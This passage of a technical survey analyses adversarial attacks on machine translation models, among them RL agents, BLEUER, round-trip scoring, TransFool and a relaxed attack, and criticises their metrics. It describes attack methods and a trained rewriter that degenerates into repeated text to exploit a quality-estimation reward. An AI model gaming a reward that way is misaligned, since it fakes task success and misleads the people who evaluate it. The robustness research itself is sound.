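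Here $r_s$ is the estimated probability of a match, or zero for a rejected sentence, and $r_d$ is the relative decrease in BLEU. The episode ends early if the discriminator rejects the whole batch. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the agent can earn up to 10 points in total for surviving and 5 for halving BLEU, so it gains little by badly damaging the source sentence.

Training makes a decision more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less, so it never has to differentiate BLEU. The expected reward comes from the critic, a part of the agent that learns to predict it.

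The discriminator's negative examples are sentences that the agent has edited, whether or not their meaning changed. Because it doesn't learn from human judgments of meaning, it may learn to recognize the agent's typical edits instead of real mismatches in meaning. Training ends when the discriminator can no longer exceed 52% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why random noise scored higher

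To compare attacks, Zou and colleagues divided the relative decrease by the amount of change in the source:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y, \text{refs}) - \text{BLEU}(y', \text{refs})}{\big(1 - \text{chrBLEU}(x', x)\big) \cdot \text{BLEU}(y, \text{refs})}$$

$x$ and $x'$ are the original and altered inputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are the model's outputs for them. chrBLEU is BLEU computed on characters instead of words. The table gives the results for a Chinese–English transformer that takes whole words as input and scores 41.16 without an attack. The gradient search uses Michel and colleagues' loss with the agent's candidate words. Human raters used Michel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5 to judge how well the altered source kept the original meaning.

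| Attack | BLEU after attack | chrBLEU of inputs | Relative decrease | Normalized (RD) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 20% of tokens | 29.68 | 0.892 | 0.279 | 2.580 | 1.39 |
| Random noise, 30% | 19.94 | 0.781 | 0.516 | 2.350 | 1.10 |
| Gradient search, 20% | 33.46 | 0.749 | 0.187 | 0.746 | 3.23 |
| Gradient search, 30% | 29.86 | 0.676 | 0.275 | 0.847 | 2.49 |
| Learned agent | 33.72 | 0.804 | 0.181 | 0.952 | 3.73 |

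By the normalized score, random noise beats the learned agent by a wide margin. The lighter noise has

$$\frac{0.279}{1 - 0.892} = \frac{0.279}{0.108} \approx 2.58$$

while the agent has $0.181 / 0.196 \approx 0.92$, slightly below the published 0.952. Noise lowered BLEU about one and a half times as much as the agent did, and the smaller denominator turned this into nearly three times the score.

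Heavier noise did almost twice as much damage as lighter noise but scored lower, because the score divides damage by the measured change in the source, which was twice as large. Like Henderson and colleagues' adversarial gain, the score grows without limit as that change approaches zero.

Division exaggerates the gap, but the underlying problem is chrBLEU, which counts intact characters. Random noise leaves most of the characters in place, yet the raters gave the result 1.39, and even a 2 on their scale means that key information differs. Adding the two parts, as Michel and colleagues did, still gives the lighter noise a higher score than the agent, 1.17 against 0.98. (RD exceeds 1 exactly when this sum does.)

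Zou and colleagues marked the noise results with an asterisk and excluded them, since an attack that breaks the meaning of the source doesn't produce adversarial examples. This was the right decision, but only the human ratings justified it, and the formula still ranks the remaining attacks. When the gradient search changed 30% of the tokens instead of 20%, its normalized score rose from 0.746 to 0.847 while its human rating fell from 3.23 to 2.49.

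The scores are even more extreme in English because 20% noise leaves chrBLEU at 0.949. Against an English–German transformer, noise scored 6.9 and the agent scored 2.7.

Without the noise, the agent had the highest normalized score against four of the seven models tested and the highest human rating against six. Optimizing BLEU directly was therefore not clearly more damaging than optimizing a token-level loss, although the edits were usually a little more faithful.

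One example shows the difference in faithfulness. The source sentence described 40 million French voters choosing the seventh president of the Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The gradient search changed "16" to "6" and the president to a foreign minister, and the model translated both changes correctly. The agent only rewrote the Chinese numerals for five and seven as digits and replaced a counting word with an equivalent one. In the resulting translation, the voters "will elect five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

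The agent's edits also don't seem to be tailored to the model it trained against. Zou and colleagues used agents trained against recurrent networks to attack transformers, and vice versa. In three of six cases, the swapped agent lowered BLEU more than the agent trained against the model under attack. An English–German recurrent model's BLEU fell from 25.35 to 21.27 with its own agent and to 17.18 with the transformer's. The transformer's agent makes heavier edits, which may account for some of the difference.

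### BLEUER: following the gradient of a predicted score

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, used gradients to optimize a prediction of BLEU instead of BLEU itself. Their attack, BLEUER, adds layers to the encoder, the part of a translation model that turns the source sentence into vectors. They had the model translate sentences with known references, computed the BLEU scores, and trained the new layers to predict those scores by minimizing squared error.

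Let $z$ be the encoder's output and $f(z)$ the predicted BLEU score. The attack repeatedly moves $z$ away from a prediction of 1:

$$z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon \nabla_z \big(f(z) - 1\big)^2 = z - 2\varepsilon\,\big(1 - f(z)\big)\,\nabla_z f(z)$$

This lowers the predicted score when the prediction is below 1. The factor $1 - f(z)$ oddly makes the steps smallest for the sentences that the model is expected to translate best. If the gradients have equal length, a sentence with a prediction of 0.3 moves seven times as far as one with a prediction of 0.9.

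As described, BLEUER alters these internal vectors and passes them straight to the decoder, which writes the translation. This produces no altered sentence that a person could type or check for a change in meaning. A variant called the MBART attack uses the same gradient to replace input tokens, but the paper also prints an altered sentence for BLEUER itself and limits how far its substitute tokens may be from the originals. The reported results therefore seem to come from a version that changes text, though Burnyshev and colleagues don't explain how it converts vectors into words.

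They also don't report how closely the predictions match true BLEU scores. The match is probably loose, because the extra layers receive neither the translation nor the reference and so can learn only which source sentences tend to score badly. The layers also learned from ordinary sentences, while the attack pushes the vectors toward values that may never have occurred in training.

Burnyshev and colleagues compared BLEUER with a gradient attack that replaces tokens and with random typing errors. For each attack they subtracted the similarity of the clean and adversarial outputs from the similarity of the two inputs. A positive difference means that the output changed more than the input. These are the results for the best settings of each attack:

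| Similarity metric | Random typing errors | Gradient attack | BLEUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| chrF | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

BLEUER has the smallest difference in every row, including the BLEU row. Random errors, which require no knowledge of the model, have the largest.

They conclude that translation models are robust, because in most of their tests the output changed only about as much as the input, as it would if the models had translated the changed input. They attribute this robustness to the models' architecture and the amount of training compute and data.

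The argument works for edits that change the meaning, but not for harmless ones. A robust model should translate a sentence with a stray space exactly as before, so even a proportional change in the output would be a failure. In the printed BLEUER example, the attack changed "Cars get many more miles to the gallon." to "Cars get many more miles to the gall on." One verb changed in the Russian translation, so that the cars "receive" miles instead of covering them. With the full stop counted as a word, BLEU is 0.66 for the two inputs and 0.71 for the two outputs. The difference is negative, which counts against the attack even though a stray space caused a mistranslation.

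BLEUER's weak results are poor evidence that the models are robust, because random typos did more damage. Peters and Martins found that OPUS, a small translation model, lost most of its quality when every word contained a typo.

### Cost and the need for references

A token-level loss lets an attacker estimate the effect of every possible replacement after one backward pass, but the attacker needs the model's parameters. Untargeted versions, such as the one by Michel and colleagues, also need a reference for each sentence. Zou and colleagues write that such losses may become invalid when an edit changes how the text splits into tokens. BLEU avoids this problem because it scores the finished translation.

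Zou and colleagues' agent takes about 30 hours to train on one graphics card, using the same sentence pairs as the attacked model. Once trained, it needs only source sentences. In a test on 800 Chinese inputs with equal memory, it was much faster than the gradient search. Training it therefore makes sense for someone who needs many adversarial examples, for instance to make a model more robust. Zou and colleagues trained the model on 1.3 million altered sentences mixed with the originals. Its BLEU score on attacked inputs rose from 35.48 to 40.31, while its score on clean text fell by only 0.46.

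Morpheus needs no training, but it requires a reference and a new translation for every word form it tries. Black-box searches can become very slow when they have more words to choose from. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports that WSLS, a black-box attack that replaces words, took 1,905 seconds per example. The paper's own attack took about 19 seconds because it optimized against another model with known gradients and used the target model only to test the results. BLEUER needs references only to train its predictor, but it requires full access to the encoder.

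### Optimizing a score's blind spots

A search for low BLEU may find correct paraphrases as well as mistranslations, since both share few words with the reference. Token-level losses don't solve this problem, because lowering the probability of "helps" can lead the model to write either "assists" or "arrests". A direct search, however, can exploit any flaw in the score it optimizes.

Recent attacks use other scores to guide their search. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports BLEU but searches with a classifier. Two attacks from 2026 optimize a translation score directly. Their sentences are newly written and have no reference translations, so they use neural networks that estimate quality without one.

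Zogaj and colleagues trained their rewriting model by comparing several rewrites of the same sentence and making the better ones more probable. The main reward was five times the drop in estimated translation quality. For English to Italian, the average estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.48, whereas instructing the untrained model to write difficult sentences gave an average of 0.64.

With further training, the estimated translation quality kept falling, but the rewrites degenerated. A sentence about Guinness losing its cool became "High-five" repeated seven times. This lowered the estimated quality of its translations by about 0.3, which added 1.5 points to the reward, while failing the test of similarity to the original subtracted only 0.8. Zogaj and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model by checking the naturalness and variety of its rewrites.

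They also trained a version against Sentinel, a network that estimates difficulty from the source sentence alone, much as BLEUER's predictor does. This lowered the Sentinel score, as intended, but did not make the actual translations worse. Their estimated quality rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* had more success with Sentinel. Its method replaces tokens by following the gradient of the Sentinel score along with a measure of grammaticality. The stronger version adds a second stage that repairs the text by minimizing perplexity. Because the attack optimizes the Sentinel score directly, the paper tests the results with xCOMET and human ratings instead. The average xCOMET score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Human ratings of translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error.

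Random edits were again surprisingly effective at lowering the automatic score. For all five target languages, replacing random words with common ones lowered Gemini 3 Flash's xCOMET score more than the optimized attack did. For Czech, the score fell to 0.78 with random replacement and 0.81 with the optimized attack. The optimized texts had about the same perplexity as the originals, but people rated their grammaticality at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals. Creating 700 texts with the method's two versions took about 204 GPU hours, or 17 minutes per text.

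The optimized texts don't have to keep the original meaning, since the purpose is to build harder test sets. For example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

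## Round-trip translation as a substitute for a missing reference

If an attack changes the meaning of the source sentence, the original reference translation no longer matches it, and a faithful translation looks like a failure. Wu and colleagues discounted many targeted attacks for this reason, but untargeted attacks have the same problem.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, use a Chinese sentence to illustrate the problem with keeping the original reference after the source changes. In the sentence, a conference chairperson credits "high and new technologies" with the development of Asia, Europe and America. They replaced three expressions, so that the technologies became "the high-level leadership", "development" became "growth" and the verb of opinion became "said". The model's English output reflected all three changes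 and was as good as its translation of the original; both left out America. But its BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. The new output shares no three-word sequence with that reference, so its score would be zero without smoothing.

Zhang and colleagues also supply a corrected reference for the altered sentence. With punctuation marks counted as words, the standard formula gives the original output 36 against its own reference and the new output 34 against the corrected one, so almost the whole drop disappears.

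Scoring both sides of the attack, as Michel and colleagues proposed, would not have prevented the mistake. The BLEU score between the two Chinese sentences is 0.61, and the relative decrease is 0.93. Their sum is 1.54, well above the threshold of 1.

The old reference can also hide a failure. In October 2020 a user reported that Google Translate gave the same Chinese output for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". The Chinese meant that he had won. The second translation is badly wrong, but it scores the same against the old reference as the first, so the relative decrease is zero.

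### Comparing each sentence with its own reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is round-trip translation. Let $f$ be the attacked model and $g$ a trusted model that translates in the opposite direction. The attacked model translates a sentence $x$, the trusted model translates the output back, and the result is a reconstruction of the source:

$$r(x) = g(f(x))$$

The original sentence $x$ and the altered sentence $x'$ each go through this procedure, and BLEU, written $S$ below, compares each with its own reconstruction. The adversarial effect is the difference between the two scores:

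$$E(x, x') = S\big(x, r(x)\big) - S\big(x', r(x')\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues contrast two definitions of an adversarial example. Definition 1, which summarizes earlier work, requires that the change to the source is small, the clean output scores well against the reference, and the adversarial output scores badly against the same reference. Definition 2 keeps the first two conditions but replaces the third with the requirements that the original sentence can be reconstructed well and that $E$ reaches a chosen threshold. It therefore still needs a reference for the original sentence, but not for the altered one.

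Their two summary scores need no reference at all. For $N$ attacked sentences, the Mean Decrease (MD) and the Mean Percentage Decrease (MPD) are

$$\text{MD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, x_i'), \qquad \text{MPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E(x_i, x_i')}{S\big(x_i, r(x_i)\big)}$$

A sentence whose original reconstruction scores zero counts as zero in both.

Round-trip translation can catch the election error. Suppose the original had been "John Biden just won the election" and its reconstruction was perfect, for a score of 1. The sentence with "lost" has the same Chinese translation, so its reconstruction also says "won". Its score is 0.38 with the halving rule for smoothing, and $E$ is 0.62. With the ungrammatical "win" of the actual report, however, $E$ could be zero. A back-translator would probably write "won", which matches neither "win" nor "lost", so both sentences would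 get the same score.

### Results on the NIST test sets

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, WSLS, is a black-box search that maximizes $E$, the quantity they report. It replaces 20% of the words in a sentence, choosing from each word's ten nearest neighbors in a language model's embedding space after a parser removes ungrammatical candidates. A greedy first pass picks the most damaging replacements, and a local search then swaps some for better ones.

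They attacked a Chinese–English transformer on six test sets from NIST, the US standards institute. Without an attack, the reconstructions had an average BLEU score of 62.12.

| Attack | Choice of positions and replacements | Mean Decrease | Mean Percentage Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-lexical | both random | 34.28 | 48.63% |
| ROGR | random positions, most damaging words | 42.96 | 70.75% |
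| GOGR | both most damaging | 56.97 | 94.38% |
| WSLS | as GOGR, then local search | 57.51 | 95.60% |

Nearly all of the gain over random replacement comes from the greedy choices, and the local search adds about half a point. The percentage decrease is useful for comparing models with different starting scores. WSLS lowered a recurrent model's score by only 43.45 points, but that model's reconstructions were worse to begin with (47.34), and the percentage decrease was almost the same at 93.86%.

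Zhang and colleagues then gave the altered sentences from the 2002 test set to two online translators. Baidu's reconstruction score fell from 41.81 for the original sentences to 18.61 for those optimized against the recurrent model and 17.30 for those optimized against the transformer. Bing's fell from 38.15 to 15.51 and 14.68, respectively.

These drops of more than 20 points don't show that the search itself transfers well. ROGR, which picks its positions at random, brought Baidu and Bing down to between 17.13 and 19.96. WSLS had beaten ROGR by 18 points on the same test set when attacking the transformer it was built against. There is also no result on Baidu or Bing for purely random replacements, which would show how much damage comes from changing any fifth of the words.

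One of the published examples of success is debatable. The altered Chinese sentence was about outbreaks of disease and ended with the claim that "these patients may cause thousands of deaths". Bing's translation left out the patients and attributed the deaths to the outbreaks or diseases. The translation is unfaithful to the source, but it also corrects a claim that made little sense.

### Other reasons for a bad reconstruction

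A reconstruction can score badly even if both translations are correct. Suppose an attacker changes "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order" to "policeman succours protesters to keep the assembly in order". A faultless system would translate both verbs as "hilft", and a faultless back-translator would return "helps". The original sentence would score 1 and the altered one 0.75, so the attack would appear to have made the translation a quarter worse even though the German is the same.

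The drop in BLEU grows quickly with more replacements. If an attacker replaces four evenly spaced words in a 20-word sentence with rare synonyms, and the back-translator returns the common words, BLEU falls to 0.31. This 69% decrease involves no mistranslation, yet it is larger than the one the random baseline achieved in Zhang and colleagues' test. The 95.60% decrease for WSLS is harder to explain this way, because a score so close to zero means other words must have changed too.

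Those other words may have changed during back-translation. *SemMT* (2020), which uses round trips to test translation software, raises the concern that a round trip tests two systems without showing which one failed. The risk is greater under attack, because a search that maximizes $E$ can exploit weaknesses in either model. Zhang and colleagues used the same back-translator when they tried their altered sentences on Baidu and Bing, so an attack on the back-translator could look like a successful transfer.

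Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the back-translator on the NIST sets to make it reliable, and took its subsequent score of 82.94 BLEU on those sets as evidence that it was. But the attacked sentences came from the same sets, so the back-translator had been trained on the Chinese sentences it was supposed to reconstruct. Given a correct translation of an altered sentence, it might output the memorized original instead. In the conference example, the comparison would then be between the altered and original Chinese, which have a BLEU score of about 0.61, so a perfect translation would appear to have lost 39% of its quality.

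*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured this kind of memory using farm machinery manuals. Oksanen planted errors in translations in 24 languages, for example by weakening "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate the text back into English. The untuned model's back-translations revealed 87% of the errors (excluding deleted conditions, which the automatic check judged unreliably). Oksanen then fine-tuned the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, which share many sentences with the test manuals. The share of errors revealed fell to 67%, and for weakened obligations it fell from 94% to 30%. For example, an Estonian instruction saying that used oil "should" be collected came back with "must", as in the original English.

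The back-translator's scores rose during the same training, from 50.9 to 70.7 in chrF and from 80.0 to 84.9 in COMET, so a high score on familiar text is poor evidence that a back-translator is faithful. Memorized text hid errors in Oksanen's test, which compared the back-translation with the original English, but it would create apparent errors in Zhang and colleagues' test, which uses the altered sentence for comparison.

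Memory probably isn't the main reason for the large decreases, though. WSLS still reached percentage decreases of 92.22% and 92.48% on English–German and English–Russian models, where the back-translators were fine-tuned on test sets from earlier years. Random replacement reached about 43%.

### A second round trip

In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the back-translator could cause the drop even after such fine-tuning. In their example, the attack replaced a Chinese word for "huge" with one for "light". The attacked model translated the new sentence well, and the error occurred in the back-translation.

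They added a round trip that starts in the target language. If $y$ is the reference for the original sentence and $y' = f(x')$ the adversarial output, the two percentage decreases are

$$d_{\text{src}} = \frac{S(x, r(x)) - S(x', r(x'))}{S(x, r(x))}, \qquad d_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{S\big(y, f(g(y))\big) - S\big(y', f(g(y'))\big)}{S\big(y, f(g(y))\big)}$$

An altered sentence counts as adversarial only if $d_{\text{src}}$ is above one threshold and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is below another. A small $d_{\text{tgt}}$ means that the adversarial output changed little in its own round trip, so the back-translator presumably translated it accurately. This check should also expose a back-translator that produces memorized text instead of translating its input. If it turned "high-level leadership" back into technologies, the second round trip would also end with technologies, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ would be large.

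The check removed about 10% of the examples in an English–French experiment. Training on the rest raised the model's BLEU score on noisy web text to 36.36, compared with 35.73 without the check and 35.02 without any adversarial training. But the attacked model does the last translation in the second round trip and may fail again there. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the check then discards genuine adversarial examples. For Chinese–English, they also set the first threshold at 0.01, so a 1% fall in the reconstruction score was enough.

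Training required a correct translation of each altered sentence, so a language model edited the reference to match the altered source. When a Chinese word for "support" was changed to one for "oppose", for example, the model made the same change in the English. This supplies the missing reference directly, as long as the model makes the right substitution.

Another option is to skip the return trip and compare the source directly with the translation. Oksanen trained the same small model to do this, and it detected 90% of planted errors, up from 22%. But on genuine Finnish translations, 19 of the 20 alerts Oksanen checked were false, mostly because the translator had expressed an obligation or a negation differently.

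### The altered source still matters

A good round-trip test would show whether the model translated the altered sentence correctly, but not whether a reader would take that sentence for the original. Zhang and colleagues' example of an effective attack has this problem. They changed the conference to a convention, and the model wrongly translated its chairperson as "the chairman of the npc standing committee", a body of China's national legislature. But the altered sentence also credits the leadership instead of technology, the same change of meaning as in their example of an ineffective attack.

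The sentence can still be an adversarial example, since a correct model would have translated it properly. But it would be of little use to an attacker who wants to corrupt the translation of a particular message without changing the message. Definition 2 requires a small change, but Zhang and colleagues enforce this only through the choice of neighboring words. They do not report the average similarity between the original and altered inputs, human ratings of meaning, or the value of $E$ for either the effective or the ineffective example.

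### Comparing the outputs instead

Comparing the system's outputs with each other requires neither a separate reference translation nor a back-translator. *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (2019) starts from the idea that a perfectly robust system would translate a sentence with a grammatical error exactly as it translates the corrected version. The output for the corrected sentence can therefore serve as the reference.

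Niu and colleagues call their two-way output comparison consistency, and they call the ratio of the reference scores after and before the change robustness. They used both to compare three ways of splitting words into subwords. BPE always splits a word the same way, while BPE-Dropout and SentencePiece vary the splits during training. The three English–German models were almost equal on clean text but not when about a tenth of the words contained a misspelling:

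| Splitting method | BLEU, clean input | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 39.70 | 74.0% | 60.6 |
| SentencePiece | 39.85 | 80.0% | 66.4 |
| BPE-Dropout | 39.65 | 83.6% | 70.7 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order here and in nearly all of the other tests. The advantage did not extend to social media text with natural errors, possibly because the training data already contained common misspellings.

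Niu and colleagues call consistency "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness, but it is sufficient only if the change preserves the meaning, as misspellings and changes of letter case usually do. The outputs for the two election sentences are perfectly consistent, but one of those outputs is wrong. In the conference example, the two outputs are equally good but have a BLEU score of only 49.83 against each other. For attacks that replace whole words, comparing outputs therefore fails in the same two ways as using the old reference.

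### Round-trip scores as a measure of quality

People used round trips to judge translation software long before anyone used them to score attacks. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) tested the practice on four texts and five free online systems. The BLEU scores of the forward translations and the reconstructions were practically uncorrelated (−0.04). For example, "tit for tat" became nonsense in Portuguese ("melharuco para o tat") but came back perfectly, while an English sentence about a home page became acceptable Italian but came back garbled.

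Somers found that reconstructions often scored better than the forward translations, especially when the forward translation was bad. Systems of that time translated word for word when they could not analyze a sentence, so the original words tended to reappear in the reconstruction. These matches raised the BLEU score even when the words were in a jumbled order. Somers therefore left open whether round trips would have done better with human ratings.

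Later work attributes part of the poor correlation to BLEU. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) proposes metrics based on meaning instead, because BLEU penalizes paraphrases in the reconstruction. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that round-trip scores help predict forward translation scores.

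Two benchmarks from 2026 replace BLEU with language models as judges. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate English texts into seven languages and back. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of AI models. The correlation covers only three models, each with and without a reasoning mode. With six entries, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent entries. The models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark when tested on idioms, ambiguous words and other classic difficulties for round trips. These results support using round-trip scores to rank models, but LMArena ratings can't show whether a particular sentence was translated correctly.

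*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on round trips through 29 languages. On a sample of 300 reconstructions, the average score of three AI judges correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional annotators. This is evidence that the judges can tell whether two English sentences mean the same thing, but it doesn't test the quality of the translation in between. Burkert and colleagues note that errors in the two directions may cancel out and that their scores can't show which direction failed.

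They also use the same model in both directions, which may make cancellation more likely. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024), a comparison of systems for Italian and a variety of Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, found lower round-trip scores when a different model translated the text back. Zhang and colleagues' separate back-translator is an advantage here.

Scoring attacks with a judge that compares meaning would remove the penalty for rare synonyms. The judge would accept "helps" as a reconstruction of "succours", whereas BLEU subtracts a quarter. The score would still fall whenever the back-translator made a mistake.

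## Losses with several terms: TransFool, a relaxed optimization attack and a classifier-guided attack

An adversarial example against a translation system should keep the meaning of the original sentence, read naturally and cause a bad translation. Most of the attacks above leave at least one of these conditions out of the search and check it afterwards, if at all. In 2023, Sahar Sadrizadeh, Ljiljana Dolamic and Pascal Frossard published TransFool, an untargeted white-box attack with a separate loss term for each condition. The same year, they published a relaxed optimization attack, which changed the search, and a classifier-guided attack, which changed the goal.

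### TransFool's three terms

A gradient search can't use BLEU or human judgments directly, so each term is a differentiable substitute for something else. Let $x'$ be the altered input with $k$ tokens and $y$ the reference translation with $m$ tokens. A language model $g$ supplies embeddings $v_i$ for the original tokens and $v'_i$ for the altered ones. In TransFool, Sadrizadeh and colleagues look for the input that solves

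$$\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + \beta L_{\text{perp}}$$

with

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_f(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v'_i}{\|v_i\|\,\|v'_i\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{perp}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_g(x'_i \mid x'_1, \dots, x'_{i-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is a probability from the attacked model and $p_g$ is one from the language model. The weights are $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 1.8$. Like Seq2Sick, TransFool takes gradient steps in an embedding space and projects the result back onto real tokens.

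The adversarial term substitutes for BLEU against the reference. It falls as the reference's words become less probable, but it doesn't count how many of them disappear. Suppose all ten words of a reference have a probability of 0.9. If an attack lowers one of them to 0.000001, the term falls by 1.37. If it lowers five of them to 0.4, where other words could overtake them, the term falls by only 0.41. The search would therefore favor the first change, even though it may remove only one of the reference's words from the translation. Each probability also assumes that the model has produced the reference correctly up to that point, which is no longer true once the real output differs from the reference. TransFool limits the effect of this mismatch by checking BLEU during the search and stopping once the score has fallen to 40% of its original value.

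The similarity term stands in for a judgment about whether two sentences mean the same thing. It compares them token by token and averages the cosine distances. In a sentence of 20 tokens, with $\alpha = 20$, replacing a word therefore adds the distance between the old word and the new one to the loss. If an antonym has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the original word, the swap adds 0.3. Ignoring fluency, the swap still lowers the total loss if it reduces the typical probability of the reference's words by more than about a quarter. A single "not" could do that, since the reference no longer fits the new sentence.

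The third term is the logarithm of perplexity, used in place of human judgments of fluency. Doubling the perplexity adds $1.8 \times \ln 2 \approx 1.25$ to the loss, more than replacing one word in 20 with a word whose embedding is at right angles to the original's. However, the language model assigns lower perplexity to common wording even when it is wrong. An attack that replaces a rare surname with a frequent noun may lower this term while changing what the sentence is about.

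People also rated TransFool's sentences, giving them an average of 67.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency. Both averages were better than those for the two baselines that Sadrizadeh and colleagues used, Seq2Sick and Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbor attack, kNN. With an average similarity of 67.8, the raters may still have thought that the meaning of many sentences had shifted.

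### Similarity from a sentence encoder

All three of the group's attack papers compare inputs automatically with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The practice comes from the encoder usually called USE, which Cer, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018). Its more accurate version runs a transformer over the sentence, adds up the resulting word vectors and divides by the square root of the sentence's length, giving a vector of 512 numbers. The encoder learns from several tasks at once, including relating a sentence to its neighbors in running text, matching replies to messages in conversations, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

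Cer and colleagues convert the angle between two sentence vectors $u$ and $v$ into a similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

Attack papers often use the plain cosine instead, as *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) does. The choice changes what a reported threshold means, because two vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0 but a similarity of 0.5 by this formula.

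On a standard collection of sentence pairs, the formula's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings for the transformer version and 0.719 for a faster one. Those pairs were ordinary sentences, whereas pairs from an attack differ in one or two words picked by a search, and USE has a serious weakness on such pairs. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) found that "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" have a USE cosine of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 they got by replacing "good" with "tasty". They attribute this to the encoder's training, much of which consists of predicting context, because antonyms appear in the same contexts. TransFool's similarity term uses embeddings from a language model, which also learns from context, so an antonym could pass both the search and the later check.

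Herel and colleagues measured how much this matters for attacks on text classifiers. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with neighbors in an embedding space, relied on USE to reject unfaithful edits. It changed the predicted class of 96.4% of Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews. Five people then judged 100 pairs of original and successfully altered reviews. When only pairs with a similar meaning were counted, the estimated success rate fell to 41.5%. On longer reviews from Yelp, it fell from 90.5% to 7.2%.

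A stricter version of TextFooler, with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar check, succeeded on only 0.3% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Thresholds on the input side can therefore determine a success rate almost by themselves. The weakness extends beyond English and USE. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, warns that its own encoder can overestimate how well very short utterances keep their meaning.

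### Halving BLEU as the test of success

TransFool's own test for success is a fall of more than half in BLEU against the reference. By that test, it succeeded on more than 60% of the sentences for English–French and English–German, against both Marian and mBART50, a multilingual translation model. Seq2Sick reached only 27.0% and 35.6% against Marian, and kNN reached 36.2% and 39.3% when the group reran it for their next paper.

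A fall by half is easy to compute but doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. If the police sentence is a perfect translation, changing "helps" to "arrests" lowers its BLEU score by only 25% and fails the test, while the harmless paraphrase about the officer lowers it by 90% and passes. Both would pass if the threshold were lowered to 20%, and there is no threshold at which only the mistranslation would pass.

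One example in the TransFool paper resembles the paraphrase. The attack changed "are" to "were", and the translation looks faithful, but its wording is now further from the reference. Because the reference is still a translation of the original sentence, even a correct change of tense counts toward the attack's success.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets its threshold in a more principled way. The attack tries to make a system output a chosen message, such as "shame on you". ChatGPT-4 wrote six rewordings of each message, and an output has to be at least as similar to the message as the least similar of these rewordings. An untargeted attack could reverse the rule and count only outputs that are further from the reference than acceptable rewordings. With BLEU, though, the paraphrase above would put that limit at about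 0.10, and very few mistranslations would score below it.

### A hundred samples per sentence

TransFool has to move from one real sentence to the next. The same group's *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* presents a second attack, which avoids this by optimizing word probabilities. Wu and colleagues' TWGA did the same a year later. The Gumbel-Softmax technique adds random noise to these probabilities and produces a blend of word vectors that is close to a single word but still has a gradient.

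The loss has only two terms, with no separate one for fluency. The first is the attacked model's training loss on the reference, which the attack tries to raise. The second is again a sum of cosine similarities between old and new tokens, but it uses embeddings that reflect each token's context, and rare tokens count for more. The weight $\alpha$ on similarity is 45 for Marian and 120 for mBART50.

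After 100 rounds of optimization, the attacker draws 100 sentences from the probabilities, translates them all and keeps the one with the lowest BLEU score. The results for 1,000 news sentences and the two Marian models were:

| Attack | Target language | Success rate | Relative decrease, BLEU | Relative decrease, chrF | USE similarity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | French | 36.24% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 19.32% |
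| Seq2Sick | French | 28.11% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 14.40% |
| Relaxed attack | French | 71.79% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 12.24% |
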